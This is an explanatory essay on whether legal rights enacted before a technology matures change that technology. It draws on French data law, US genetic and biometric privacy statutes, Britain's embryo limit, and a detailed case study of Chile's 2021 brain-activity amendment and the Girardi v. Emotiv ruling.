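# Does legislating rights before a technology matures shape the technology?

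## What counts as legislating a right early, and how to tell whether it worked

An anticipatory right is a legal right that a legislature enacts before the technology it addresses is widely used, or before anyone has documented the harm it guards against. France enacted such a right against computerized profiling in 1978, Oregon enacted one for genetic information in 1995, and Chile enacted one for brain activity in 2021. Supporters of these laws generally hope to influence a technology while its makers are still deciding what to build. The evidence on whether developers have built, sold or withheld anything differently because of these laws is scattered and uneven.

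Chile shows how far a law can precede its technology. In October 2020 five senators proposed to protect mental integrity against the advance of neurotechnology, devices that connect to the nervous system to read or alter its activity (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383*). A year later the constitution had a new paragraph (Diario Oficial, *Ley Núm. 21.383*, 2021). It puts scientific and technological development at the service of people and requires the legislature to safeguard especially "la actividad cerebral, así como la información proveniente de ella" (brain activity and the information that comes from it). It leaves the detail to an implementing law, a statute that sets the duties, supervisor and penalties for a general right.

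The brain-reading products that ordinary Chileans could buy at the time were electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which pick up electrical activity through the scalp. They had fewer electrodes and lower resolution than clinical machines, and an eye movement or a nearby electronic device could disrupt their signals, according to the 2020 review *Beyond Technologies of Electroencephalography-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Rómulo Fuentes, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, wrote in January 2021 that science was far from recording even a tiny part of brain activity well enough to decode a thought. Three jurists at the same university, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák, quoted him in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* (2021) to support their view that the amendment answered a speculative problem.

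Crude devices could still be useful. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* notes that brain activity alone may reveal whether someone is attentive or distracted, drowsy or alert, and *A scoping review on the use of consumer-grade EEG devices for research* describes a study in which a consumer headset accurately identified stroke patients with a blocked large blood vessel. By August 2026, CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) was reporting on sensors and implants that let people steer computers, robots and wheelchairs without moving, and on software that predicts when a person will be most productive. The technology did arrive, at least in part, but it is difficult to say whether Chile's right, or any of the others, influenced its form.

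### Rights, bans and safety standards

In Sciena's *We must expand human rights to cover neurotechnology*, the ethicist Marcello Ienca argues for acting early because society cannot simply react once harmful misuse has reached the public. López-Silva and Madrid, in *Sobre la conveniencia de incluir los neuroderechos en la Constitución*, question whether the current state of research makes legislation necessary. Both positions reflect the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it.

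In practice it can be hard to say whether a law came early. French ministries and social security funds already ran hundreds of computer centers in 1978, so computing was hardly new. But decisions about a person's character still rarely rested on a machine's output, and the French law of that year addressed those decisions. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) bars courts from basing a judgment of human behavior on an automated profile, and bars public and private bodies from relying on such a profile alone. The law also created a regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), whose *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980) observed that many inventions had upended people's lives without any response from the legislature, and that computing was different because public opinion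 was already alarmed. In 1974 the press had exposed SAFARI, a plan to use one identity number across all public files, and the resulting fear prompted the law before anyone had been hurt.

How well a harm is documented is also a matter of degree. The US Senate passed an early version of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2003, when the evidence of genetic discrimination was "largely anecdotal", according to *Can You Keep a (Genetic) Secret?* (Everett, 2004). Yet one railway had already tested its workers' genes. A few known cases don't amount to a documented harm, but they make it harder to say whether a law came early or late.

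A right differs from a ban in that it belongs to a person, who can invoke it and usually waive it by consenting. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which sets a ban, no British licence can authorize keeping a human embryo after the primitive streak, a line of cells, appears at about fourteen days. A couple who want to donate an embryo for longer study cannot waive this limit. The Act is still a useful comparison because Parliament set the limit long before any laboratory could reach it. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that embryos survived in the laboratory for only about seven days until 2016, when two groups sustained them for twelve to thirteen.

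Safety standards govern the device, not what happens to the recordings it makes. In the United States, medical-device rules cover brain implants, while consumer headsets go largely unregulated, according to *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025). An implant could pass every safety test and still send its recordings to an advertiser, and a right over those recordings would do nothing about a faulty electrode.

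A right is easier to draft after harm has been documented, because the legislature then knows whose conduct it wants to stop, whereas early drafters have to guess. Zaror Miralles and colleagues complain that the Chilean text never establishes who must obey it and refers only in general terms to scientific and technological development.

### Ten early laws and their enforcers

Somebody also has to enforce an early right, and legislatures have made very different choices about who. Oregon's first genetic privacy act had no express enforcement provisions, according to the State of Oregon's *History of Oregon's Genetic Privacy Law*. Six years later the state added a criminal penalty, a role for the attorney general and a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations themselves. Britain used criminal penalties from the start. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology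 Act 1990*, a researcher who keeps an embryo past the limit faces up to ten years in prison.

| Year | Law | What the technology could do at enactment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | France: computerized files and automated decisions | Large computers held national files; one health system listed children for priority monitoring | A regulator (CNIL); prosecutors |
| 1990 | United Kingdom: limit on embryo research | Laboratories kept embryos alive for about seven days | A licensing authority; prosecutors |
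| 1995 | Oregon: genetic privacy | Tests predicted some diseases before symptoms appeared | No express provision; since 2001 individuals, blood relatives, the attorney general and prosecutors |
| 1998 | Illinois: genetic privacy | Tests found single-gene disorders; the Human Genome Project was unfinished | Individuals, by private right of action |
| 2008 | United States: GINA | Companies had just begun selling DNA tests to consumers | Employment: a federal agency and, after a complaint to it, individuals. Health insurance: mainly public authorities |
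| 2008 | Illinois: biometrics (fingerprints, face scans and similar) | Shops were trying out payment by fingerprint | Individuals, by private right of action |
| 2009 | Texas: biometrics | Much the same as in Illinois a year earlier | The state attorney general |
| 2021 | Chile: brain activity | Consumer headsets gave coarse readings, such as drowsy or alert | Anyone affected, by asking a court for constitutional protection |
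| 2024 | Colorado: neural data (information from measuring a person's nervous system) | Headsets for sleep and mental health were on open sale; implants were in clinical trials | The attorney general and district attorneys |
| 2021–2024 | Early AI laws, such as New York City's on hiring software | Software already ranked job applicants; chatbots reached a mass public only in late 2022 | Mostly public authorities |

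Illinois and Texas legislated on biometrics within about a year of each other, with the same technology in mind, but gave the power to sue to different people. A technology can also change within months of a vote. In September 2008, the year Congress enacted GINA, researchers showed they could detect one person's genetic profile in a pool of many people's data. The National Institutes of Health and other institutions then closed public databases they had thought anonymous, as the State of Oregon committee on genetic privacy noted at the time.

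### Five outcomes

Suppose a state gives people a right over the recordings that sleep-tracking headbands make of their brains. Several things might follow.

- The law is binding if it changes what developers build, sell or withhold. A headband maker drops its plan to sell sleep recordings to life insurers.
- It produces paper compliance if notices, policies and consent forms change while the product stays as it was. The maker adds a box to tick, and the headband goes on sending the same data to the same buyers.
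- It is dormant if it is in force but nobody uses or enforces it. Ten years pass without a complaint, while makers trade the recordings openly.
- It is redundant if older law would have given the same result. A judge orders a maker to delete a customer's recordings, and could have done so under the state's existing privacy statute.
- It is overtaken if its definitions no longer fit the technology that arrived. The law covers electrodes on the scalp, and the next headband works out sleep stages from pulse and breathing.

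That last example resembles an objection the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) raises in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, that many US state definitions of neural data cover only the central nervous system and leave out the peripheral nerves. He adds that companies can now learn a great deal about a person's mental activity from data unrelated to nerves.

Two of these labels can apply to a law at once, and a law's label can change over time. Britain's fourteen-day embryo limit constrained almost nobody for a quarter of a century, because embryos in the dish died well before fourteen days. Laboratories now destroy embryos at fourteen days because the law requires it, according to Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*. Someone who judged the limit in 2010 would have called it idle, so any verdict on an early law needs to state when it was made.

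### Four questions to ask of any such law

Court files, complaints and regulators' reports can usually show whether anyone invoked the right, but this is weaker evidence of whether the right worked than it seems. In 1979 a group of French doctors asked CNIL to rule on the way social security funds examined statistical tables of their work before expelling them from the public insurance scheme. CNIL found no breach of the rule on automated profiles, so invoking the right changed nothing. An absence of complaints is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that everyone obeys the rule.

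One way to judge whether an early right worked is to ask whether older law would have given the same result. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had advised in 1995 that existing disability law covered genetic discrimination. Everett recounts that the American railway stopped its tests when the agency intervened, years before GINA existed. In Chile, the Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to erase a former senator's brain data in 2023, but critics told Spichak that ordinary data protection law was enough to explain the outcome. Often the older law has never been tested in court, so the claim that a new right is redundant is a prediction about what a judge would do. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, said in the same article that she did not understand advocating new rights "without testing the boundaries of existing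 rights in court".

One test is whether the law changed the behavior of the companies, employers, insurers or officials it addresses. The timing of a change matters as much as the change itself. France's health ministry ran a system called GAMIN, which used doctors' forms on newborns and their families to list children for priority monitoring. The ministry cut the social part of the form heavily, but CNIL dates that step to before the 1978 law. The minister may have been preparing for the government's 1976 bill, or may simply have shared the public's worries.

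To judge whether an early law shaped a technology, researchers need to know whether the product changed or only the paperwork, and paperwork is much easier to study. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain and mind, surveyed 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology and found that 29 gave the company full rights over the data, according to Spichak. Repeating that survey after a new law would show whether companies had rewritten their contracts, but someone would have to examine the headsets to find out whether they had stopped sending recordings to company servers. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, would like such data to stay on the device that collects it. A law that achieved this would change the device's design in a way researchers could detect.

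### The missing comparison

All of these questions except the one about invocation depend on what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. CNIL faced this problem almost immediately. By 1980 it had heard of no case in the management of public employees where a decision about someone was based on a computer profile alone. A supporter of the law could count that as success, but CNIL credited administrators who resisted the trend and unions who insisted that a human being should judge human behavior. Both explanations may be right, and the absence of breaches cannot show how much the law contributed.

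The usual remedy is to compare places that adopted a law at different times, which researchers call a natural experiment. Genetic privacy seems suited to this because at least 29 US states had passed some kind of law by 2003. Everett reports that a survey of genetic counselors in several states found that having such a law made little difference to patients' decisions about testing. Even so, nine years after Oregon's act, she judged that the laws were untested in court and their effects unclear. Comparing states is even harder for products, because a company that sells one headset nationwide may redesign it for the strictest state. Customers everywhere would then get the change, and a comparison between states would show no difference. Chile's amendment covers the whole country, so it can only be compared with other countries, which differ from Chile in many other ways.

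Famous cases are also misleading. Surveys by the American Management Association between 1999 and 2001, covering more than a thousand companies, found only a handful that tested employees' DNA, even though the railway's tests drew wide press coverage and seemed to some to confirm a new era of genetic discrimination. Similarly, one memorable Supreme Court victory against a headset maker is weak evidence about the companies that no one took to court.

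Supporters of early rights most want to keep harmful products off the market, but that effect is the hardest to find. When a company drops a project at the planning stage, there is no recall or lawsuit, and outsiders seldom learn that the project existed. The evidence that does surface tends to come from people with a stake in the answer. Oregon's 1995 act made genetic information the property of the person it came from, and two years later the drug company SmithKline Beecham sponsored a bill to repeal that clause, which it said was harming research, as State of Oregon recounts. The worry was that research subjects might one day claim to own the results, which may well have discouraged some studies. But legislators could not inspect studies that nobody had begun, and the company reporting the damage wanted the clause repealed.

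## Theory: why an early right might bind and why it might fail

Supporters of early rights rely heavily on theory because abandoned products leave so little trace. Much of that theory starts from the British scholar David Collingridge, who described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, control "has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a car's design was easy to change, but nobody could have predicted how cars would pollute the air or that lead in gasoline would cause trouble. Today the effects are obvious, but the car is very hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it.

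The dilemma alone does not justify early legislation. Collingridge thought that trying to predict a technology's effects was bound to fail, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, such as his advice to keep several technical options open and to be wary of systems with high fixed costs and long lead times. Applied to law, that advice favors rules a legislature can easily revise over constitutional rights, which are about the hardest kind of rule to revise.

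Croy objects that Collingridge treats prediction as all or nothing. If people really knew nothing about a technology's future, they couldn't tell how much to give up for flexibility, and might as well choose a path at random. But they usually know something, and sometimes they know a lot more than at other times. For example, the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the gasoline car were in 1908.

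The record of environmental and safety regulation partly supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of it, observes that new technologies often carry familiar risks, because a pollutant behaves the same way whatever emits it. Regulators also tended to catch up with established industries. Cars, for example, did get cleaner, though the work began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article counts this as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay. Delay may be more harmful with personal data, because a brain recording can't be recalled once data brokers have copied it.

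Neurotechnology has both familiar and unfamiliar risks. A legislature can describe the harm done when an employer buys neural recordings to screen out workers, even without knowing what future sensors will be like. It is much harder to say in advance how a device that alters mood might affect someone's sense of self. But waiting for better information can make intervention less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which border closures work far better before the disease has spread, even though officials know less then.

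### The pacing problem

A related complaint is that law cannot keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the pacing problem and describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions. An article in The Bridge (2018) cites the writer Larry Downes's view that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, regards Collingridge's dilemma as more or less the same problem, with early control as the implied solution. That reading omits the other half of the dilemma, which is that a timely law may rest on a bad guess. If lateness were the only problem, any early law would be an improvement, and passing Chile's amendment would have been enough to make it succeed.

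Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to the image of a race between law and technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she complains that it treats law and technology as things with measurable positions, though nobody has explained why that makes sense. She had argued in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that the law doesn't need to catch up with most new technology, because existing law covers what people do with it. The law against murder, for example, applies whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

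When technology does cause legal trouble, Bennett Moses distinguishes four kinds.

- A new practice may need a rule of its own, as road traffic did.
- Existing law may become unclear. Once one woman can carry another's genetic child, a statute that refers to a "mother" is ambiguous.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little. American courts used to admit business records as evidence only in their original form, which a constantly updated computer file doesn't have. Many courts changed the rule to let printouts in.
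- A rule may lose its point. Under a California statute of 1872, a husband who lived with his wife was the legal father of her child unless he was impotent. Blood tests later gave courts a better way to tell, and the state changed the rule in 1980.

An anticipatory right helps mainly where a new practice needs its own rule, and sometimes where the law is unclear. It can easily cover too much or too little, because its drafters must describe conduct that nobody has engaged in yet. Bennett Moses seems to assume that law normally follows technology. She writes that no one would suggest the law needed rules for rail vehicles before rail travel was possible.

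*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) adds that people who worry about the pace of technology tend to treat it as an outside force acting on society. If that were true, there would be little reason to legislate early, since no law could alter the technology's course. The case for early rights depends on the opposite view, that designers respond to incentives, including legal ones.

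### How an early right could work

The political argument for acting early is that no industry yet exists to fight the law. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) explains that when a technology harms many people slightly and enriches a few companies greatly, the companies have much more reason to organize than the people harmed. The health risks of leaded gasoline were known as early as the 1920s, yet industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years.

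But companies with a stake in the technology often already exist in a neighboring business, like the drug company behind Oregon's repeal bill. The fight may also come later, once an industry has grown up and asks the legislature to amend the right. Few people have a reason to defend the right until they start using the technology. Established industries also sometimes lose. In 1890 only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States had train brakes, according to Bennett Moses, and three years later Congress made the railroads fit safety equipment.

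An early right may also work as a signal to investors and designers. An investor who expects a ban on selling brain recordings will leave those sales out of a headset company's valuation, and an engineer may decide to process the recordings on the device. Such choices are easy to make at the design stage, but people will make them only if they hear about the law, expect somebody to enforce it and can tell what it requires. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that everyone must act to preserve human life, and doubts that it would lead any manufacturer to design a safer car. Rwanda's rules for civilian drones are easier to design for. As Crootof and Ard describe them, they set a safety threshold, such as a maximum stopping time, and leave the method to the company. The market also has to be large enough to justify a redesign.

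Third, an early right might settle who controls the data before companies' contracts do. Without one, the company that makes the device writes the terms and can keep the recordings. With one, it has to ask the user first. Crootof and Ard make a similar point about legal presumptions in general. They argue that when the law permits a technology by default, the people it harms have to campaign for a change, whereas under a restriction the technology's supporters have to. But the right may not protect users for long if they can sign the data away by ticking a box while setting up the headset.

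Even a vague right gives judges a text they can apply to later technology. US copyright law covers copying "by any method now known or later developed", so courts can apply it to machines its drafters never saw. But somebody has to bring a case, and the judges have to read the text in light of its purpose, which Bennett Moses notes they do more readily in some countries and periods than in others. Litigants may also use a law in ways nobody intended. Courts have recognized that Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is meant to advance free speech. Crootof and Ard point out that Airbnb has nonetheless invoked it against restrictions on short-term rentals.

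### How it could fail

The most obvious danger is that the drafters describe the wrong device. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and the act did nothing about most of it. Sometimes the technology never arrives. Crootof and Ard recall that some lawyers proposed new international regimes for weather modification in the late 1960s and 1970s, but they turned out to be unnecessary.

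A wrong description is a reason to wait only if it does damage. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal the 1992 act, and says Congress would simply have to pass another law to reach its original goal. The mistake is more serious if the first law makes a second one less likely, or if companies can cite it as proof that their conduct is legal.

A general right may also lack an implementing law, as Chile's still does. Legislators who postpone the details assume that their successors will have the time and the will to supply them. By then an industry may exist to oppose those successors, and the advantage of acting early is lost for the detailed rules, which companies would notice most. Even without an implementing law, courts in some countries can apply a constitutional right directly.

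In 1990 the American legal scholar John Dwyer described "symbolic legislation" as statutes that promise a great deal, earn credit for the people who vote for them and leave the hard choices to an agency. His main example was the part of the Clean Air Act on toxic pollutants, which required an ample margin of safety regardless of cost. Taken literally, it could have closed whole industries, so the Environmental Protection Agency regulated very few substances. Early rights are especially likely to be symbolic, because legislators meet little opposition to a right such as mental privacy when hardly anyone sells a product that would violate it. But calling a law symbolic is a claim about legislators' motives, which are hard to prove, and a law passed for show can still have effects if a court or regulator later takes it seriously.

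An early right can also fail, less seriously, by duplicating existing law. *Regulating the new* (Leenes, 2026) describes the call for new rules as a knee-jerk reaction and warns that a new name can hide an old activity. People who think of e-commerce as new may not notice that the law on distance selling already covers it. Whether duplication makes an early right useless depends on how clear the older law is and how easily people can use it. Someone who could win under a general privacy statute after three years of argument still benefits from a law that settles the point explicitly.

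Another worry is that a first law makes everyone feel the matter is settled. This assumes that legislatures have limited attention and that one law uses it up, which is plausible but not inevitable. For example, states have added five protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which its drafters designed for additions. Crootof and Ard also mention sunset provisions, which prompt legislators to revisit a law by ending it on a set date unless they renew it.

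### Naming the device or naming the harm

*Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that the less settled a technology is, the harder it is to regulate, and that regulators should restrain the impulse to step in early. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to govern new technologies may give up the durability and generality of existing law.

Legislators who act early have to decide how specifically to describe the technology. A technology-specific rule covers a particular device or type of data, while a technology-neutral rule covers a harm or use, whatever the technology. Most rules fall between the two. In Crootof and Ard's example, a town that wants a safe park could ban AK-47s, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt other people.

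The best argument for neutral drafting is that early legislators usually know more about the harm they fear than about the device that will cause it. A neutral rule can survive a change of device, and it gives companies no reason to prefer one design over another that does the same damage. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas takes a similar view of AI. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he is skeptical of bans on particular techniques, which may have both civilian and military uses or no clear link to a harm, and would focus on what systems can do.

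Supporters of specific drafting can reply that a company needs to know whether a rule applies to it. A vague rule may make the company's lawyers more cautious without changing its products. It also moves power from the legislature to whoever interprets it, including the companies themselves. Differences between technologies also sometimes justify different rules. Bennett Moses notes that a legislature might reasonably restrict junk faxes more than junk email, because their costs differ.

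She uses car brakes to show why careful wording cannot make a law future-proof. A rule that requires anti-lock brakes favors one technology. A rule that every car must stop within a certain distance on a wet road treats existing brakes equally, but is unfair to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule against harmful collisions would allow the bouncing car, but might not cover vehicles that fly. Only a duty to preserve human life would cover every case, but engineers could not design a car from it.

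She advises writing the rule at the most general level that still works in practice and letting an agency fill in the detail, since an agency with technical experts can update its rules faster than a legislature can. Part of this advice is weaker in the United States now, because she relied on the doctrine that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

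Under her approach, a statute creating an early right would name the harm and leave a regulator to list the devices. Chile named a very broad interest and set up no regulator to fill in the detail. The US states that protect neural data risked being too specific instead, because each had to define which measurements of which nerves count.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a well-aimed rule prevents harm worth 60. Compliance costs 10 if the rule comes early and 50 if it comes late, when companies have to rebuild products already on sale. A legislature that waits will aim well, for a net gain of 60 − 50 = 10. A legislature that acts early will aim well only with probability *p*, for a net gain of 60 − 10 = 50 if it does. The choice therefore also depends on what happens if the early rule is badly aimed.

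If the legislature can replace a misaimed rule later, companies have wasted 10 but the late rule still brings in its usual 10, so a miss has a net value of zero. Acting early is then worth 50*p* on average, which beats the 10 from waiting when *p* is above 0.2.

If the misaimed rule blocks the later one, perhaps because everyone thinks the matter is settled, the result is a loss of 10 that nobody repairs. Acting early is then worth 50*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 60*p* − 10, and is the better choice only if *p* is above one third.

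There may also be a one-half chance that nobody ever enforces the early rule, whether or not it is well aimed. Companies then ignore it, so it costs nothing and prevents nothing, but it still blocks the later rule. The value of acting early falls by half, to 30*p* − 5, and *p* has to be above 0.5 for acting early to be better than waiting. If companies instead respond to the unenforced rule by spending 10 on paperwork that protects nobody, *p* has to be above two thirds.

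With these numbers, a legislature can act on a fairly poor guess, provided it can correct it later. At a *p* of 0.25, acting early is worth 12.5 if the legislature can replace a bad rule and 5 if it can't, while waiting is worth 10. A sunset clause could therefore determine whether an early law is a good idea, which is close to what Collingridge advised about technology.

The model leaves out a good deal, some of which favors acting early. It assumes that the late rule will pass, although by then an industry may be fighting it. If that rule has only an even chance of passing, waiting is worth 5, and the threshold in the case where a bad rule blocks a better one drops from one third to one quarter. The model also assumes that the late rule would prevent all of the harm, though some would occur while the legislature waited.

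Redundancy has the opposite effect. If older law already prevented 40 of the 60, a late rule would cost more than it saved, and an early rule would be worth passing only if *p* were above 0.5.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) used a more elaborate model to simulate the spread of generative AI. In the simulation, starting to regulate a year earlier cut the burden on society by about 64 percent, while more efficient enforcement cut it by about 30 percent. The result partly reflects how the model works, since its turning point is twice as sensitive to the starting date as to the length of the rollout. The comparison also does not measure how likely a legislature's rule is to hit the right target.

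Collingridge would probably have objected to using *p* at all, because he thought that early decisions are made in ignorance, with no probabilities to go on. Croy's reply applies here too. A legislature needs only a reasonable idea of whether its chances are better than one in three, and it may well have that for a familiar harm.

A deeper problem is that the model assumes the technology will take the same form whatever the law says. Suppose a legislature writes its rule for headsets that store recordings on the device. Manufacturers might build such headsets because of the rule, so that even a doubtful guess about the technology turns out to be correct. They might also switch to a sensor that the rule doesn't mention, and the rule would then no longer fit a technology it had described well. Either choice changes *p* after the legislature has voted.

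## Case study: Chile's protection of brain activity

Chile's amendment grew out of a list of rights that scientists had drawn up. In 2017 Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, Sara Goering and other researchers published an article in *Nature* calling for international agreements to protect neurorights, which shield the brain and mind from technology that reads or alters brain activity. Yuste later spoke at the Congreso del Futuro, a science event that the Chilean Senate organizes. According to *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical study of the reform (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), Guido Girardi, a physician who chaired the Senate's committee on future challenges, began working with Yuste in 2019.

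The bill that Girardi and four other senators introduced in October 2020 listed five neurorights:

- mental privacy, which covers a person's brain data
- personal identity and autonomy
- free will and self-determination
- fair access to technology that enhances mental ability
- protection from biased algorithms and automated decisions

These rights would require very different things. Mental privacy would limit what holders of the recordings could do with them. Fair access to enhancement would probably require the state to fund or ration it, and the senators left open who would get to enhance their brains and how. The right against bias extended well beyond neurotechnology, since their examples included software that selects job applicants or romantic partners. To show that the matter was urgent, they cited an August 2020 demonstration in which Elon Musk's company Neuralink wirelessly recorded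 the neural activity of a pig running around its pen.

### From a prohibition to an instruction

The constitutional text they proposed was much shorter and named none of the five. It would have prohibited any authority or individual from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's physical or mental integrity without consent. The rule applied to everyone and required them to get consent first, so a company could have broken it. The prohibition was dropped before the amendment became law. The legislative history compiled by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile shows how the wording changed in the Senate.

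| Date | Proposed by | Treatment of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Five senators | Nobody may use technology to alter a person's physical or mental integrity without consent |
| January 2021 | The president | No mention of the brain; science and technology must serve people and respect their life and integrity |
| January 2021 | Girardi | Access to neural activity only where a statute allows it and the person or a representative consents; a separate right over neural data |
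| January 2021 | Senator Coloma | Protection of identity and freedom against changes caused by medical intervention |
| April 2021 | The Senate | A statute should tend especially toward safeguarding brain activity and the information from it |
| October 2021 | Enacted text | A statute must especially safeguard brain activity and the information from it |

The committee merged the three proposals of January 2021. The president's sentence opened the new paragraph, and Girardi's concern with neural data became an instruction to future legislators. Belisario and colleagues conclude that none of the five neurorights became a right of its own, and attribute this retreat to the difficulty of defining concepts such as "mind" and "thoughts". After the bill left the Senate, legislators did strengthen one verb, so that a statute "must safeguard" brain activity rather than only "tend" toward doing so.

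Almost no one in Congress voted against the reform. The Senate approved it in principle by 37 votes to none in December 2020 and approved its text by 39 to none in April 2021, when approval required 29 of its 43 members. The Chamber of Deputies approved the reform by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues find the unanimity worrying and think it reflects the absence of any substantive debate.

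The Senate's record only partly supports them. In the first debate, Senator Huenchumilla pointed out that the constitution already protected mental integrity, and asked the committee to consult constitutional law professors. Senator Insulza shared his doubts and abstained, but changed his vote when Huenchumilla decided to support the bill. The committee then invited a constitutional law professor, along with the film director Werner Herzog, and the wording changed a great deal between the two votes. Even so, senators had very little to lose by voting for the amendment. Senator Lagos told his colleagues they should be proud of it, although it would probably not fully repair the very poor image of politics. This is close to what Dwyer meant by symbolic legislation, though one senator's remark is weak evidence of why the other 38 voted as they did.

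In the same debate, Senator Navarro complained that his bill to stop employers from using genetic tests against workers had been stuck in a committee of the Chamber since the Senate passed it in 2014. Like the brain-activity bill, it would have created an early right over information from the body. But it would have restricted every employer in the country, while the brain-activity bill affected an industry that barely existed in Chile. The genetic bill may have stalled for other reasons, but the contrast fits the theory that a right is easiest to enact before anyone has a stake in opposing it.

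### What the new paragraph covers

Read literally, the paragraph gives Congress the duty to protect brain data, and a headset company has no new obligations until Congress passes a statute. The Supreme Court later read it more broadly, as a direct mandate of protection.

The amendment does not define brain activity. The term plainly includes the electrical signals that a headset picks up, and presumably also the activity that an MRI scanner measures. Because the amendment protects brain activity as well as the information drawn from it, it should also apply to a device that stimulates the brain without recording anything. Software that guesses someone's mood from their typing or tone of voice probably falls outside the amendment, because it never measures the brain.

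The phrase "information that comes from it" is harder to interpret. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* argues that the phrase clearly covers more than the raw electrical signal, but leaves open how far protection continues once software has turned the signal into a score or profile. Suppose a headset records a worker's brain waves, an app converts them into an attention score, and the employer combines a year of scores with sales figures to decide whom to promote. The score clearly comes from brain activity, and so does the promotion list, though less directly. The amendment gives no test for deciding where protection ends.

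There are good reasons to protect more than the raw signal. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino point out that nobody knows what today's recordings will reveal in a few years. They compare the recordings to old tissue samples that hospitals stored for diagnosis. Nobody could tell whom an unlabeled sample came from until genetic analysis made it possible. They also cite research suggesting that neurotechnology can already reveal a person's age, sex and sexual orientation, though they regard reading thoughts and intentions as closer to science fiction.

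The senators placed the paragraph beside the right to life and to physical and mental integrity. This may have been their most practical decision, because that right is one of the rights that people in Chile can enforce through a *recurso de protección*. In this action, an appeals court can order immediate measures when an unlawful or arbitrary act takes away, disturbs or threatens a listed right. The sponsors noted this advantage in their bill. It meant that someone could take a company to court over brain data even if Congress never passed an implementing law.

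### *Girardi v. Emotiv*

Girardi himself brought the first such case. In March 2022, five months after the amendment took effect, he received an Insight, a wireless headset he had ordered from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company. Its sensors record the brain's electrical activity, and according to Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), the resulting data cover gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity.

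To use the headset, Girardi created an account in Emotiv's cloud and accepted the company's terms, then installed its software on his computer and accepted the terms again. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export or import recordings of his brain activity without upgrading to the paid "PRO" version. He started recording, and said he then learned that the company had saved everything in its cloud.

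His lawyers argued that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance, commercial use of his data and being identified from anonymous recordings. They relied on the constitution and on Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 data-protection law, which requires companies to take due care of personal data and lets people have their data erased or blocked. Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a customer closed an account, and the lawyers said this violated the right to erasure. They asked the court to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling the headset in Chile until it did, and delete Girardi's recordings.

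Emotiv replied that Girardi had given express consent and had suffered no actual harm. It argued that the dangers he listed were hypothetical and would apply to any online service that handles personal data. He could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked to, and he had not answered the company's emails on the subject. Emotiv added that it followed European data-protection rules, which are stricter than Chile's. It said its research used only anonymous data, which Chilean law treats as statistics and does not protect.

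The Santiago Court of Appeals sided with Emotiv in May 2023. Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"*, explains that the judges treated the case as a dispute over a purchase and personal data. Girardi had agreed to the terms at each stage and had not supplied the evidence the court wanted of a present and concrete threat to him. But because Emotiv was willing to delete his recordings, the court ordered it to do so within 15 days.

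The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 9 August 2023. It quoted the new paragraph and the sponsors' reasons for proposing it, then cited several international declarations on science and human rights. Its most specific argument came from Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on scientific research on human beings. The law requires researchers to get a person's prior, express, free and informed consent in a signed document, and usually to ask again if the terms of the study change. The court held that Emotiv could not avoid this requirement by making the data anonymous, and could not infer consent to research from the terms a customer accepts when buying a device.

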